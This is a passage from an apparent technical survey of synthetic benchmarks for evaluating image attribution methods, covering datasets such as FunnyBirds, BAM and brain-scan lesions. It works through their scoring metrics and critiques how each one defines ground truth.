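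Scores for different rules are also hard to compare because the masks differ in size. Under the linear rule, the mask covers both possible positions, since a missing T is as informative as a visible L. This mask contains at least 512 pixels, or 12.5% of the image. The rigid rule uses smaller pieces, and its mask contains about 64 pixels, or 1.6% of the image, before its edges are softened. A uniform map would have roughly eight times the share of its attribution inside the mask under the linear rule.

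XOR also shows a problem with the statistical definition of importance. Half the images in each class have an added T and half have a subtracted one, so a pixel in the T is informative about the label only together with the L. Similarly, a suppressor is informative only together with the pixel it corrects. Testing pixels one at a time for statistical association with the label would exclude both, while testing them jointly would include both. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting features that are associated with the label "by construction", but importance then depends on the benchmark's design rather than on the statistics.

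*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a shared platform for such benchmarks, describes an older dataset that allows tighter control over suppression. The images are only 8 by 8 pixels. The signal consists of two blobs on the left side and the distractor of two blobs along the top, which overlap in the top left corner. The distractor's strength is unrelated to the label. The top right blob contains only the distractor, so a model can use it to remove the distractor from the overlapping corner. Researchers know exactly where the suppressor is and how strong it is, whereas in correlated noise it is spread around the shape.

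### Losing to an edge detector

Clark and colleagues included four baselines that do not use the model: random values, the image itself and two edge detectors. One of the edge detectors, the Laplace filter, responds where brightness changes abruptly. It beat nearly all the attribution methods on correlated noise under the rigid and XOR rules.

This result reflects badly on the attribution methods, but the images favor the Laplace filter. Clark and colleagues blurred the correlated background with a filter 10 pixels wide and the edges of the shapes with one only 1.5 pixels wide, so the shapes are almost the only sharp things in the picture. The Laplace filter measures second derivatives, which shrink with the square of the width of the blur, so a background ripple produces about 1/44 of the response of an equally strong shape edge. Under XOR, both shapes always belong to the mask, so marking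 every edge is also the right answer. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid rule because its high values of α make the shapes unusually conspicuous.

The comparison shows that a good score on these images does not prove that a map depends on the model. Adding a distractor tetromino would make the test harder for the filter.

Attribution maps can resemble edge maps on photographs as well. *Feature salience* reports that five methods gave a translucent watermark extra importance whether or not it had been linked to a class during training. The watermark's presence explained over 45% of the variation in its relative importance, and its link to the class explained at most 3%. Some of that attribution may be correct, because networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse when one appeared.

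### Artificial lesions on brain scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) came closer to varying only the background. They placed two faint circular lesions, each 10 pixels across, on slices from brain scans and on Perlin noise, a cloudy random texture from computer graphics. They used the same lesion positions in both datasets and cut the noise to the outline of a brain. The network had to tell images with lesions from images without.

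It reached an average accuracy of 98.3% on the noise and 94.2% on the scans. Budding and colleagues then tested eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions:

- Gradient scored relatively well on both backgrounds.
- One version of LRP did well on the scans but less well on the noise.
- PatternNet did better on the noise than on the scans.
- Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background in their maps.

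A ranking on one background may therefore not carry over to another, even when the shapes are the same. The maps from Gradient and LRP looked clearer and sparser on the scans, so the realistic background wasn't always harder. This differs from SMERF, where photographs lowered the scores of all methods. Brain scans vary much less than photographs of stadiums, which may explain part of the difference.

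The choice of score mattered because the lesions are so small. Together they cover about 157 of 26,880 pixels, or 0.6%. Budding and colleagues found that almost every method got a high ROC-AUC, the probability that a random lesion pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. If every lesion pixel scores higher than 90% of the background, the ROC-AUC is 0.9, but nearly 2,700 background pixels, seventeen times the area of the lesions, still score higher than the lesions. They preferred precision-based scores, which would be low in this case.

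On images without lesions, three methods produced maps that seemed to show lesions, mostly on the scans. The researchers couldn't score these maps because the images had no lesions for a mask to mark. The maps may be wrong, or they may show spots that the network partly mistook for lesions.

A later benchmark, *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), puts three to five lesions in every slice. The lesions in a slice are either all regular or all irregular in shape, and the network has to classify the slice accordingly. Every image now has a mask, but the evidence is redundant because one clearly irregular lesion is enough to determine the label. A lesion's outline also matters more than its interior, but the mask weights both equally.

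### Small shapes in a crowd

The six kinds of shape in the *Where's Waldo?* dataset vary at random in colour, size, position and rotation. Four standard networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds they hadn't seen in training.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* treats any attribution on the background as an error, because the background doesn't predict the class. But background pixels can act as suppressors, which don't predict the class themselves but help the network use the pixels that do. For example, an empty red circle on a red-and-white shirt is visible only through its contrast with the pixels beside it, so a network may need those pixels to find the outline. Leaving a narrow margin around each shape out of the score would allow for this.

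The paper uses the dataset mainly to judge evaluation metrics that need no ground truth. It runs ten attribution methods on the four networks, measures how similar each map is to the mask, and checks which metric's scores agree best with that similarity. Average Drop, a widely used metric, agreed least. It measures how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the highlighted regions, so a map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score.

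The paper's own metric, ARCC, showed the best agreement. It is the harmonic mean of three scores, so one low score pulls the result down. The first score measures how much more the network's confidence drops when the highest-ranked pixels are altered than when the lowest-ranked ones are. The second measures how stable the map is when recomputed on a masked image, and the third measures how little of the image the map highlights.

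The paper then ranks attribution methods by ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the Waldo images. The methods based on class activation maps use an early layer, whose feature maps are finer but noisier than those of the last layer. To reduce the noise, the paper's RefineCAM method multiplies the early layer's map by the maps from all deeper layers, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. Each cell below gives the average ARCC without and with RefineCAM. Swin-Tiny is a transformer and the others are convolutional networks.

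| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.47 / 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.64 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.39 / 0.36 |
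| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the network. Without refinement, LayerCAM ranks first on two networks, ScoreCAM on one and DeepLIFT on the fourth, but DeepLIFT ranks last on the other two modern designs. RefineCAM raises 13 of the 20 scores but lowers four of the five on the transformer.

ARCC also gives higher scores to compact maps, which suits the Waldo images because many of their shapes are tiny. On photographs, this can lower the score of a correct map. Suppose the network relies evenly on an object that fills half the picture, and the map marks exactly that object. The compactness score is then 0.5, so ARCC can't exceed 0.75 even if the other two scores are perfect. For a shape that covers 2% of the image, the limit is 0.99. The Waldo test therefore supports ARCC for small, sharply outlined evidence, but gives weaker support for the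 ranking on photographs.

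## Building objects from removable parts

Most real objects offer several pieces of evidence for their class, whereas a simple shape offers only one, even on a crowded background. A person can recognise a bird by its beak, wings or tail, and when a classifier gets a bird wrong, it is useful to know which of these it relied on. To test whether attribution methods can identify the parts a classifier uses, researchers build objects from parts and decide which parts distinguish the classes. In the more ambitious benchmarks, they also redraw the same object with a part missing.

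### Flowers with one distinctive part

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, made an early dataset of this kind, called an8Flower. They took a 3D model of an eggplant plant and changed one part of it to create each class. There are three versions:

- **single-6c** has six classes, which differ in the colour of the flower.
- **double-12c** adds six classes in which the same colours appear on the stem instead.
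- **part-2c** has two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem.

Oramas and colleagues rendered each class from 40 viewpoints. They cropped every picture in five ways and rotated each crop by five angles, which gave 1,000 images per class. Each image has a mask of its distinctive part. To score an attribution map, they thresholded it at a series of values and calculated the IoU with the mask at each one. Their own method had the highest average IoU on the datasets they tested. Unlike the competing methods, it has an extra training step that selects the network's most informative internal features.

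Oramas and colleagues say on the dataset's project page that it is meant to measure the coverage of an explanation. IoU suits that purpose, but it is too strict if the network identifies a red flower from a small patch of red.

The masks also don't show how the network combines colour and place. In double-12c, a red flower and a red stem belong to different classes. A network could tell them apart by recognising the stem or only by detecting that the red area is long and thin, and either method could produce the same map. The two classes of part-2c allow the same shortcut as the triangles and circles at the start, since a network could check only for balls.

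### Birds that can lose a beak

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the trained network uses. Its cartoon-like birds are built from five kinds of part, with 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings to choose from, which makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues picked 50 of these combinations at random as the classes.

To make an image, they start with a neutral body shared by all classes and attach the five parts of the chosen class. Then they add random objects to the background and vary the light and the viewpoint. They kept the cartoon look after a trial with more realistic textures. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test birds correctly, and the networks in the main experiments reached 94% to 100%.

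Because the parts are 3D objects, Hesse and colleagues can render any test image again without the beak, showing whatever was behind it. The body always stays, so no part is left floating. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one doesn't produce a complete bird of another class.

A bird without a beak would still be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove a random number of parts, from none to all five, in half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several classes, so the network is trained to assign equal probability to every class that has the remaining parts, for example one third each if three classes fit.

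This training also makes it possible to test whether the background reveals the class. When Hesse and colleagues removed all five parts, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the background doesn't reveal it. For all but one network, removing a single background object lowered the class score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases. The exception was a B-cos network, a type designed to be easier to explain, where this held in 87% of cases.

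### Scoring the map of one bird

The importance of a part is the drop in the class score when that part is missing:

importance of a part = f(whole bird) − f(bird without the part)

Here f is the class score before softmax. To compare an attribution map with these values, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part and a narrow margin around it.

Take an invented bird with a class score of 12 and three objects in the background.

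| Part | Score without it | Importance | Share of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 7 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Tail | 8 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Beak | 9 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Eyes | 11 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Feet | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Another 0.12 of the attribution falls on a box in the background and 0.04 on the body.

**Correctness** compares the two orders. The network relied most on the wings, then the tail, then the beak, while the map ranks the beak first, then the wings, then the tail. The rank correlation is 0.7. Hesse and colleagues rescale correlations to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no correlation, so this map scores 0.85.

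**Completeness** requires a yes-or-no decision about each part. Suppose a part counts as marked if it holds more than 10% of the attribution, so the map marks the beak, the wings, the tail and the box. (Hesse and colleagues choose the cut-off that gives the best balance between marking too little and too much.) Four checks follow:

- Has the map marked a set of parts that is enough to identify the class? If no other class has these wings with this tail, then the wings and tail are enough, and the map gets 1.
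- Does the prediction stay the same when only the marked parts remain on the bird? Here it does, which gives another 1.
- Does the prediction change when the marked parts disappear? It does, so the map gets 1 again.
- Has the map left unimportant things alone? Anything whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%, or 0.6 in this case, is unimportant. That applies to the feet and the three background objects. The map marks one of the four, so it gets 0.75.

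The first three results are averaged, and completeness is the mean of that average and the fourth result, (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.88.

**Contrastivity** tests whether the map changes with the class being explained. Hesse and colleagues choose two other classes that each share exactly two parts with the bird, for example one with the same beak and tail and another with the same wings and feet. The map for the first class should give more weight to the beak and tail than the map for the second class does, and less to the wings and feet. Each correct comparison earns half a point, so an edge detector scores zero because its map is the same for every class.

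If the map passes both comparisons, its overall score, the average of the three, is 0.91, even though the map is wrong about whether the beak or the wings mattered more. Only the correctness score reflects this mistake, and it counts for only a third of the average.

Uninformative maps can also get a fairly high overall score. A map with random values would get about 0.5 on correctness and contrastivity. A map that marks everything gets full marks on the first three completeness checks and none on the fourth, so its completeness is about 0.5. A map that marks nothing gets the opposite results and also scores about 0.5. An overall score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than an uninformative map's.

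### Twenty-four combinations of method and network

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations. The table shows the overall score and, after the slash, correctness for the methods that return graded attribution maps. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
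| Integrated Gradients, signs dropped | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| LRP adapted to transformers | – | – | 0.86 / 0.74 |

BagNet, a network that examines small patches of the image separately and adds up their votes, got the highest overall score, 0.90. Its attribution map is a record of those votes, so it needs no separate method to estimate them. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this close match between the network and its map explains the result. However, the map can't be used to explain other types of network.

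The ranking of the methods depends on the network. Grad-CAM is first on VGG16 but second to last on the transformer, where its contrastivity of 0.48 is no better than chance. RISE ranks above Gradient × Input on VGG16 and the transformer but below it on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients is the most consistent of the general methods. Dropping the signs of its attributions made it slightly more complete but less contrastive on all three networks, which fits the idea that negative values help show which parts are evidence against a class.

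Small gaps between scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time, the overall scores for two methods changed by up to 0.04. The largest changes were on the transformer, where they were as large as the gap between LRP and Integrated Gradients. Using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed the scores by less than 0.01, so adding test images wouldn't remove the variation between training runs.

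LIME's overall scores of about 0.3 are artificially low because Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no map and entered zeros for correctness and contrastivity, which need graded values. Its completeness was 0.86 to 0.91, about the same as for Integrated Gradients.

Correctness was weak throughout. The best result, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. On ResNet-50, none of the five methods in the table got a correlation above 0.2. *DECAF* (You, 2026) reran RISE with the original settings and came within 0.005 of the published correctness on all three networks. The correlations behind those scores were 0.58 on the transformer, 0.45 on VGG16 and only 0.12 on ResNet-50, where the published score of 0.56 makes the result look stronger than it is.

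Even these low correlations may overstate how well the methods work. Wings are much bigger than eyes, so a uniform map gives the wings more attribution. If the network also tends to rely on the bigger parts, a map that doesn't depend on the network at all would still get a positive correlation. Hesse and colleagues' results don't include a uniform map or an edge detector, so they don't show how much of the correlation comes from size. Anyone who uses the benchmark now, as *ConEx* (2026) does to evaluate a new attribution method, could easily add both.

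The parts also allow tests of explanations that aren't attribution maps. ProtoPNet, a neural network, explains its answer by showing a patch of the image and a similar patch from a training image. Of 1,000 such pairs, only 510 had a bird part in common, such as a beak. About a quarter of the patches in the test images touched no part, and 18.5% covered four or five. Hesse and colleagues could count this automatically, whereas checking it by eye would take many hours.

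### When either of two parts is enough

Removing one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately. Hesse and colleagues explicitly assume a simplified model that processes each part individually, and accept that the real network may not work that way.

Suppose a class is the only one with a hooked beak and the only one with a striped tail. The network gives the class a score of about 10 if the image contains either part and about 0 if it contains neither. The other parts make almost no difference.

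| Part | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | about 5 |
| Tail | 0 | about 5 |
| Wings | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feet | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The evidence is redundant, as with the six crosses in the test of h-Shap, so the FunnyBirds formula assigns no importance to the two parts that determine the whole result. The Shapley value gives them five points each.

A map that correctly puts half of its attribution on the beak and half on the tail has a rank correlation of −0.89 with the measured drops, so its correctness is 0.06. It passes the first three completeness checks but loses points on the fourth, because the beak and the tail both count as unimportant. A map that marked only the beak would identify a sufficient set, but it would fail the check that removes the marked parts, because the tail would keep the prediction the same.

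The opposite case, in which the network needs both parts, does less harm. Removing either the beak or the tail takes away the whole score, so the two drops add up to twice that score, but both parts still rank above the others.

Redundancy of this kind is common in FunnyBirds. With 50 classes out of 2,592 combinations, most classes have no close relatives. A bird without its eyes still fits only one class about 96% of the time, and a bird without its tail, the part with the most variants, about 86% of the time. Even the wings and tail alone are enough to identify roughly 40% of the classes. (These figures assume a typical random draw.)

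Training on incomplete birds strengthens this effect. When a bird without its beak still fits only one class, the training target is full confidence in that class. A network that learns this perfectly is equally confident with or without the beak. Removing the beak can still lower the raw class score, because confidence stays high as long as that score is far above the scores of the other classes. The benchmark ranks parts by how much their removal lowers the raw score, but training doesn't specify which part should cause the largest drop.

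Hesse and colleagues suggest that correctness is weak because the methods can't convey relative importance, or because an attribution map is too simple to describe the network. The redundancy suggests a third explanation, that the ranking they compare the maps with may be a poor summary of what the network does. Their results can't distinguish between the three.

Running the network on every version of each bird would give a better ground truth. Five parts allow 2⁵ = 32 versions, and none would be out-of-distribution because the network was trained on birds with any number of parts missing. The 500 test birds would need 16,000 images, fewer than the training set contains. The network's scores on these images would give exact Shapley values for every part and show which pairs of parts can replace each other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used the same approach when they removed the AIXI shapes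 in every combination.

The choice between the two ground truths would affect the rankings. In a comparison of several methods on PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with outlined object parts, the target was the effect of removing single parts. Removing each part had a rank correlation of 0.48 with this target, while exact Shapley values over the parts had 0.43. The lower correlation doesn't necessarily make the Shapley values a worse description of the network, because they measure something other than the effect of removing single parts.

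### Taking a part away or repainting it

The measured importance of a part also depends on what replaces it. One test on FunnyBirds ranked the parts by how much the score changed when each was removed. The benchmark computes its ground truth in nearly the same way, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 over the three networks.

The parts were then changed in other ways, by painting over them to match their surroundings or by replacing their texture, and the resulting changes in the score were used as the target. The ranking from removal now had an average correlation of only 0.32 with this target. Removing a wing and repainting it therefore lead to quite different conclusions about how important the wing is.

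| Ranking of the parts by | Correlation with removal (ResNet-50, VGG16, ViT-B/16) | Correlation with repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each part | 0.76, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.39, 0.31, 0.28 |
| You's method, nine steps | 0.62, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.45, 0.29, 0.48 |

DECAF, You's method, follows the effect of a removal while gradually revealing the image from an uninformative starting point. It agreed best with repainting on average, but that doesn't show whether repainting or removal is the right target. FunnyBirds networks train on birds without wings but not on birds with repainted ones, so a repainted bird may be out-of-distribution, which makes removal safer in that respect.

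However, a method that removes the parts itself will get a nearly perfect score because it repeats the benchmark's own measurement, so the score isn't evidence of a better explanation. A method with access to the part outlines also has an advantage that it wouldn't have on an ordinary photograph. Results for such methods belong in a separate row, which is how You reports them.

The correlation of 0.76 on ResNet-50 is oddly low, since the two calculations are so similar. You ranks the parts by how much the class score changes when each is removed, while FunnyBirds also considers the direction of the change. The most likely reason for the gap is that removing a part sometimes raises the class score on this network. Most methods also had their lowest correctness on ResNet-50.

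### Bird silhouettes

In their framework paper, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed the colours from FunnyBirds, so each image is a white bird on black, 256 by 256 pixels. Classes that had differed only in colour became identical. Keeping one class from each identical group left 47 of the original 50.

The network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, with only its last layers trained further. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, which would be too low for a benchmark with fixed masks. The score matters less here because the ground truth comes from removing parts and measuring how this network's output changes, whether or not its predictions are right. Every pixel in a part gets the same value, which is the drop in the output when that part is removed.

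The test covered six methods. Similarity is the overlap score from the AIXI experiments. The AUC measures how well the map separates the relevant pixels from pixels chosen at random, and a random map scores 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the map's distribution is from the true one, and 0 is best. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across images.

| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
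|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 ± 0.164 | 0.932 ± 0.083 | 1.217 ± 0.664 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 ± 0.165 | 1.551 ± 1.210 |
| RISE | 0.343 ± 0.382 | 0.573 ± 0.273 | 1.915 ± 1.505 |
| Gradient | 0.378 ± 0.427 | 0.500 ± 0.026 | 1.903 ± 1.517 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 ± 0.429 | 0.555 ± 0.123 | 1.895 ± 1.510 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 ± 0.430 | 0.510 ± 0.098 | 1.905 ± 1.519 |

(The paper prints a standard deviation of 1.210 for KernelSHAP's similarity, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. It is the same number as in the divergence column, so it is probably a copying error.)

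LIME ranks first on AUC and last on similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace this to how LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into patches. The segmentation algorithm easily separates a white bird from a black background, so both methods put little attribution on the background and get a high AUC. They are much worse at dividing the attribution among the parts of the bird. This agrees with the original FunnyBirds results, where LIME was good at finding the relevant parts.

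LIME's AUC is less impressive than it looks, because both methods hide a patch by painting it black. A background patch is already black, so hiding it changes nothing and it automatically gets no attribution. Marking every white pixel would probably also get a high AUC, without any access to the network. Methods don't have this advantage on the colour version of FunnyBirds.

The average similarity of Integrated Gradients over the 470 images, 0.38, is accurate to about 0.02, so its lead over LIME is unlikely to be chance. But few images scored near that average. The standard deviation is 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so most images must have scored either very low or very high. At least a quarter must have scored above 0.5.

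This is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.51, because a map that overlaps well with the right parts should also separate them from the background. One possible explanation is that some ground-truth maps are almost flat because removing any single part hardly changes the network's output, as in the example with the beak and the tail. Two flat maps overlap almost perfectly, but their AUC is still 0.5. Plotting each image's similarity against its largest drop would show whether this happened. Until then, the similarity column is weak evidence that the gradient-based methods are better than LIME.

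Removing a part is also less clean in the silhouettes than in the original. When a coloured bird loses its wing, the body behind it becomes visible. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a part from a silhouette by turning its pixels black, so removing a wing that overlaps the body leaves a hole in the body. An eye inside the outline of the head is invisible in a silhouette, since it is white on white. Removing it still leaves a black hole, which may change the network's output and so give the eye some importance. Redrawing the silhouette from the remaining parts, with the body filled in, would avoid this.

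### Kitchens and recipes

Flowers and birds in this style look nothing like photographs, but *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces a photorealistic dataset called PseudoKitchens. It contains 12,000 renders of kitchens, each 512 by 512 pixels, with ingredients on the worktops and tables. The model has to name the recipe. There are 10 recipes and 29 ingredients. The recipe serves as the object and the ingredients as its parts, which are scattered around the room among irrelevant saucepans and utensils.

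Hill and colleagues made the dataset for concept-based models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "contains fruit", and then use those concepts to predict the label. They tested whether such a model can discover finer concepts, such as "contains apples", by itself. They didn't use the dataset to compare attribution maps.

It still has most of what an attribution benchmark needs. Every image comes with an exact mask of each visible ingredient and a file that records the objects, camera and lights, so a researcher could render the same kitchen again without the garlic. Rendering an image takes about ten seconds on a powerful graphics card. Because ingredients are sometimes hidden or out of shot, a missing ingredient wouldn't be entirely new to the network.

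The obstacle is that an ordinary network without concept labels predicted the right recipe for only 67% of the test images, so masks of the recipe's ingredients would be a poor guide to what the network used. Ground truth obtained by removing parts would still work, as it does for the silhouettes.

Some recipes would also have to be recognised by the ingredients they lack. If a fruit salad contains only fruit, and a smoothie contains fruit, milk and yoghurt, a network can recognise the salad only by the absence of milk and yoghurt. Removing pieces of fruit one at a time would never reveal that. A researcher would have to add a bottle of milk to the scene and see whether the network's answer changes.

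## Pasting objects into photographs and altering photographs

Two benchmarks start from real photographs rather than rendered scenes and control one thing in each image. Yang and Kim paste an object into a photographed scene, while Zhou and colleagues alter part of a photograph of a bird. Both teams know exactly which pixels they changed but much less about what else in the photograph a network could use, so they need other ways to establish what the network relies on.

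### One image with two labels

Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), takes ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, from COCO photographs. It pastes them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, from the MiniPlaces collection. The objects are a third to a half the size of the scene and appear at random positions. Each of the 100 pairings has 1,000 images.

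Every image has two correct labels, for example "dog" and "bedroom". Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels. They then removed the scene or the object and measured accuracy again.

| Test images | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

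A pasted dog should therefore be more important to the object model than to the scene model. This is a relative ground truth, because it compares the dog's importance in the two models without measuring it in either. The scene model doesn't need the dog, but the dog may still affect it. The scene model's accuracy rises by 1.5 points without the objects, so they seem to interfere a little. The table also doesn't show which of the dog's pixels the object model uses.

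### BAM's three measures

All three measures use the average attribution per pixel inside the object's outline, after scaling each map to run from 0 to 1.

- **Model contrast** is the object's average attribution in the object model minus its average in the scene model. Higher is better.
- **Input dependence** uses only the scene model. It is the percentage of images in which the region gets less attribution with the object there than with the original scene visible.
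- **Input independence** uses a model trained on scenes without objects. Yang and Kim adjust the pixels of a pasted dog until the model's outputs are almost the same with and without it. The measure is the percentage of images in which adding this neutral dog changes the region's average attribution by less than 10%.

Here is an invented example for one bedroom:

| Measure | First average | Second average | Result |
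|---|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | 0.60 (object model) | 0.25 (scene model) | 0.35 |
| Input dependence | 0.25 (with the dog) | 0.30 (without it) | Pass, because the dog gets less |
| Input independence | 0.36 (with the neutral dog) | 0.30 (without it) | Fail, because the change is 20% |

Yang and Kim tested six attribution methods, some combinations of them, and TCAV, which scores the influence of a whole concept such as "dog" instead of returning a map. TCAV had the highest model contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad came next, ahead of plain Gradient. On input dependence, where random regions score about 50%, Grad-CAM and Gradient did best. On input independence, unlike these two, most of the other methods gave the neutral dog much more attribution in over 80% of the images, which Yang and Kim call false positives. Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges almost regardless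 of which model it was explaining.

Kim and colleagues report that their SMERF results for a single relevant element roughly agree with BAM's. Gradient is a partial exception, since it was among the weakest methods there.

Gradient's low model contrast may come partly from the way BAM scales the maps. Suppose the object model's map assigns 1 to 5% of the dog's pixels and 0 to the rest, and the scene model's map assigns 0 to all of them. The score is only 0.05, even though the dog loses all of its attribution. A blurry Grad-CAM map can easily score 0.35 when the dog loses only part of its attribution. Comparing the share of each map's attribution that falls on the dog would reduce this advantage. The benchmark's software package, *BAM* on PyPI, includes object masks for the validation images, so users can calculate these shares.

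The false positives on neutral dogs are also open to question. Similar outputs with and without the dog show that its total effect is close to zero, but its head might raise the score for "bedroom" by 5 while its body lowers it by 5. A map showing both values would be correct, but Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, so the dog would appear bright and the method would fail. Changing the head and the body separately would show whether this happens. Users would still be misled if they thought the bright dog was why the model recognised the bedroom.

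### Making the dog more or less useful

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene models in which dogs appeared in one kind of scene, in two, and so on up to all ten. Dogs help a model recognize bamboo forests if they appear only there, but not if they appear in every kind of scene. To check this, they removed the dogs from the bamboo forest images. For the model trained with dogs in only that kind of scene, accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%.

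TCAV and Grad-CAM followed these drops in accuracy most closely across the ten models. However, the drops fell into two distinct groups, at 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in at most six kinds of scene and 2 points or less when they appeared in more. The experiment therefore shows that a method can distinguish substantial reliance from very little, but not that it can measure the amount of reliance.

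The 78% also shows that the model could still recognise most bamboo forests without the dog. Zhou and colleagues' main objection to such tests is that even if a planted object predicts the label perfectly, a network may use something else that predicts it too. They found the same problem in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which linked dog breeds to particular backgrounds. A network trained on that dataset was accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together, so the background was not a reliable ground truth.

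### Proving that a network uses the alteration

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by reassigning labels so that the original photograph poorly predicts them. With photographs of two similar species of tern, for example, they keep each species label with probability r and otherwise swap it for the other. They then alter the photographs according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every photograph in one class.

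Suppose a network ignores the watermark and recognises the true species in a fraction q of the images. It matches the new label if it recognises the species and the label was kept, or if it gets the species wrong and the label was swapped:

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

This formula is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If r is 0.8, even perfect bird recognition would give only 80%. If r is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever q is. A network that reaches 95% must therefore be using the watermark.

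The limit applies to expected accuracy, so a network could exceed it by luck on a small test set. Each pair of species has 200 test images. At r = 0.5, the chance of guessing at least 190 correctly is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. At r = 0.9, a network that always recognised the species but ignored the watermark would still get at least 190 right nearly 1% of the time. At r = 1, the argument proves nothing, because the species alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

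The same reasoning supports BAM. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so a network that ignored the objects could name only about 10% of them correctly. The object model names 91% correctly, so it must use the pasted objects. The scene model's use of them remains uncertain.

### Which pixels count

The ground truth is the joint effective region, which covers every pixel that any version of the alteration could change. It includes places where a particular image has no watermark, because a missing watermark can also be evidence, as the missing T is in the tetromino test.

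Zhou and colleagues measure the share of total absolute attribution that falls in this region. When r is 0.5 and the model's accuracy is nearly perfect, they expect that share to be close to 1, regardless of the region's size.

That expectation is slightly too strict, because the rest of the photograph can help a network interpret the altered part, even though it doesn't predict the label by itself. A centre might be dark because the researchers darkened it or because somebody took the picture at dusk, and the network could tell which by comparing the centre with the rim. The rim then works as a suppressor, like the background pixel that revealed the strength of the light. The expectation is more reasonable for a watermark, because its letters are easy to recognise by themselves.

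### How five methods did

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of eight bird species, which form four pairs that a network had trouble distinguishing. They trained ResNet-34 networks from scratch. They altered the photographs in five ways that imitate accidents that could happen during data collection, and varied the visibility of each alteration by changing its strength but not its area.

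| Alteration | Possible real cause | Weakest to strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred rim | Camera movement or retouching | Blur of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Darkened centre | Time of day or lighting | Brightness lowered by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Colour shift in a stripe | Faulty conversion between colour formats | Hue shifted by 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Noise in a stripe | Compression or lost data | 2% to 10% of pixels replaced |
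| Watermark | A photographer's or organisation's mark | Text size of 7 to 15 pixels |

In the main experiment, they trained 100 networks with r at 0.5 and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None consistently came close to a share of 1. SHAP did best, with an average share of 0.69 when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 0.40 for a random map.

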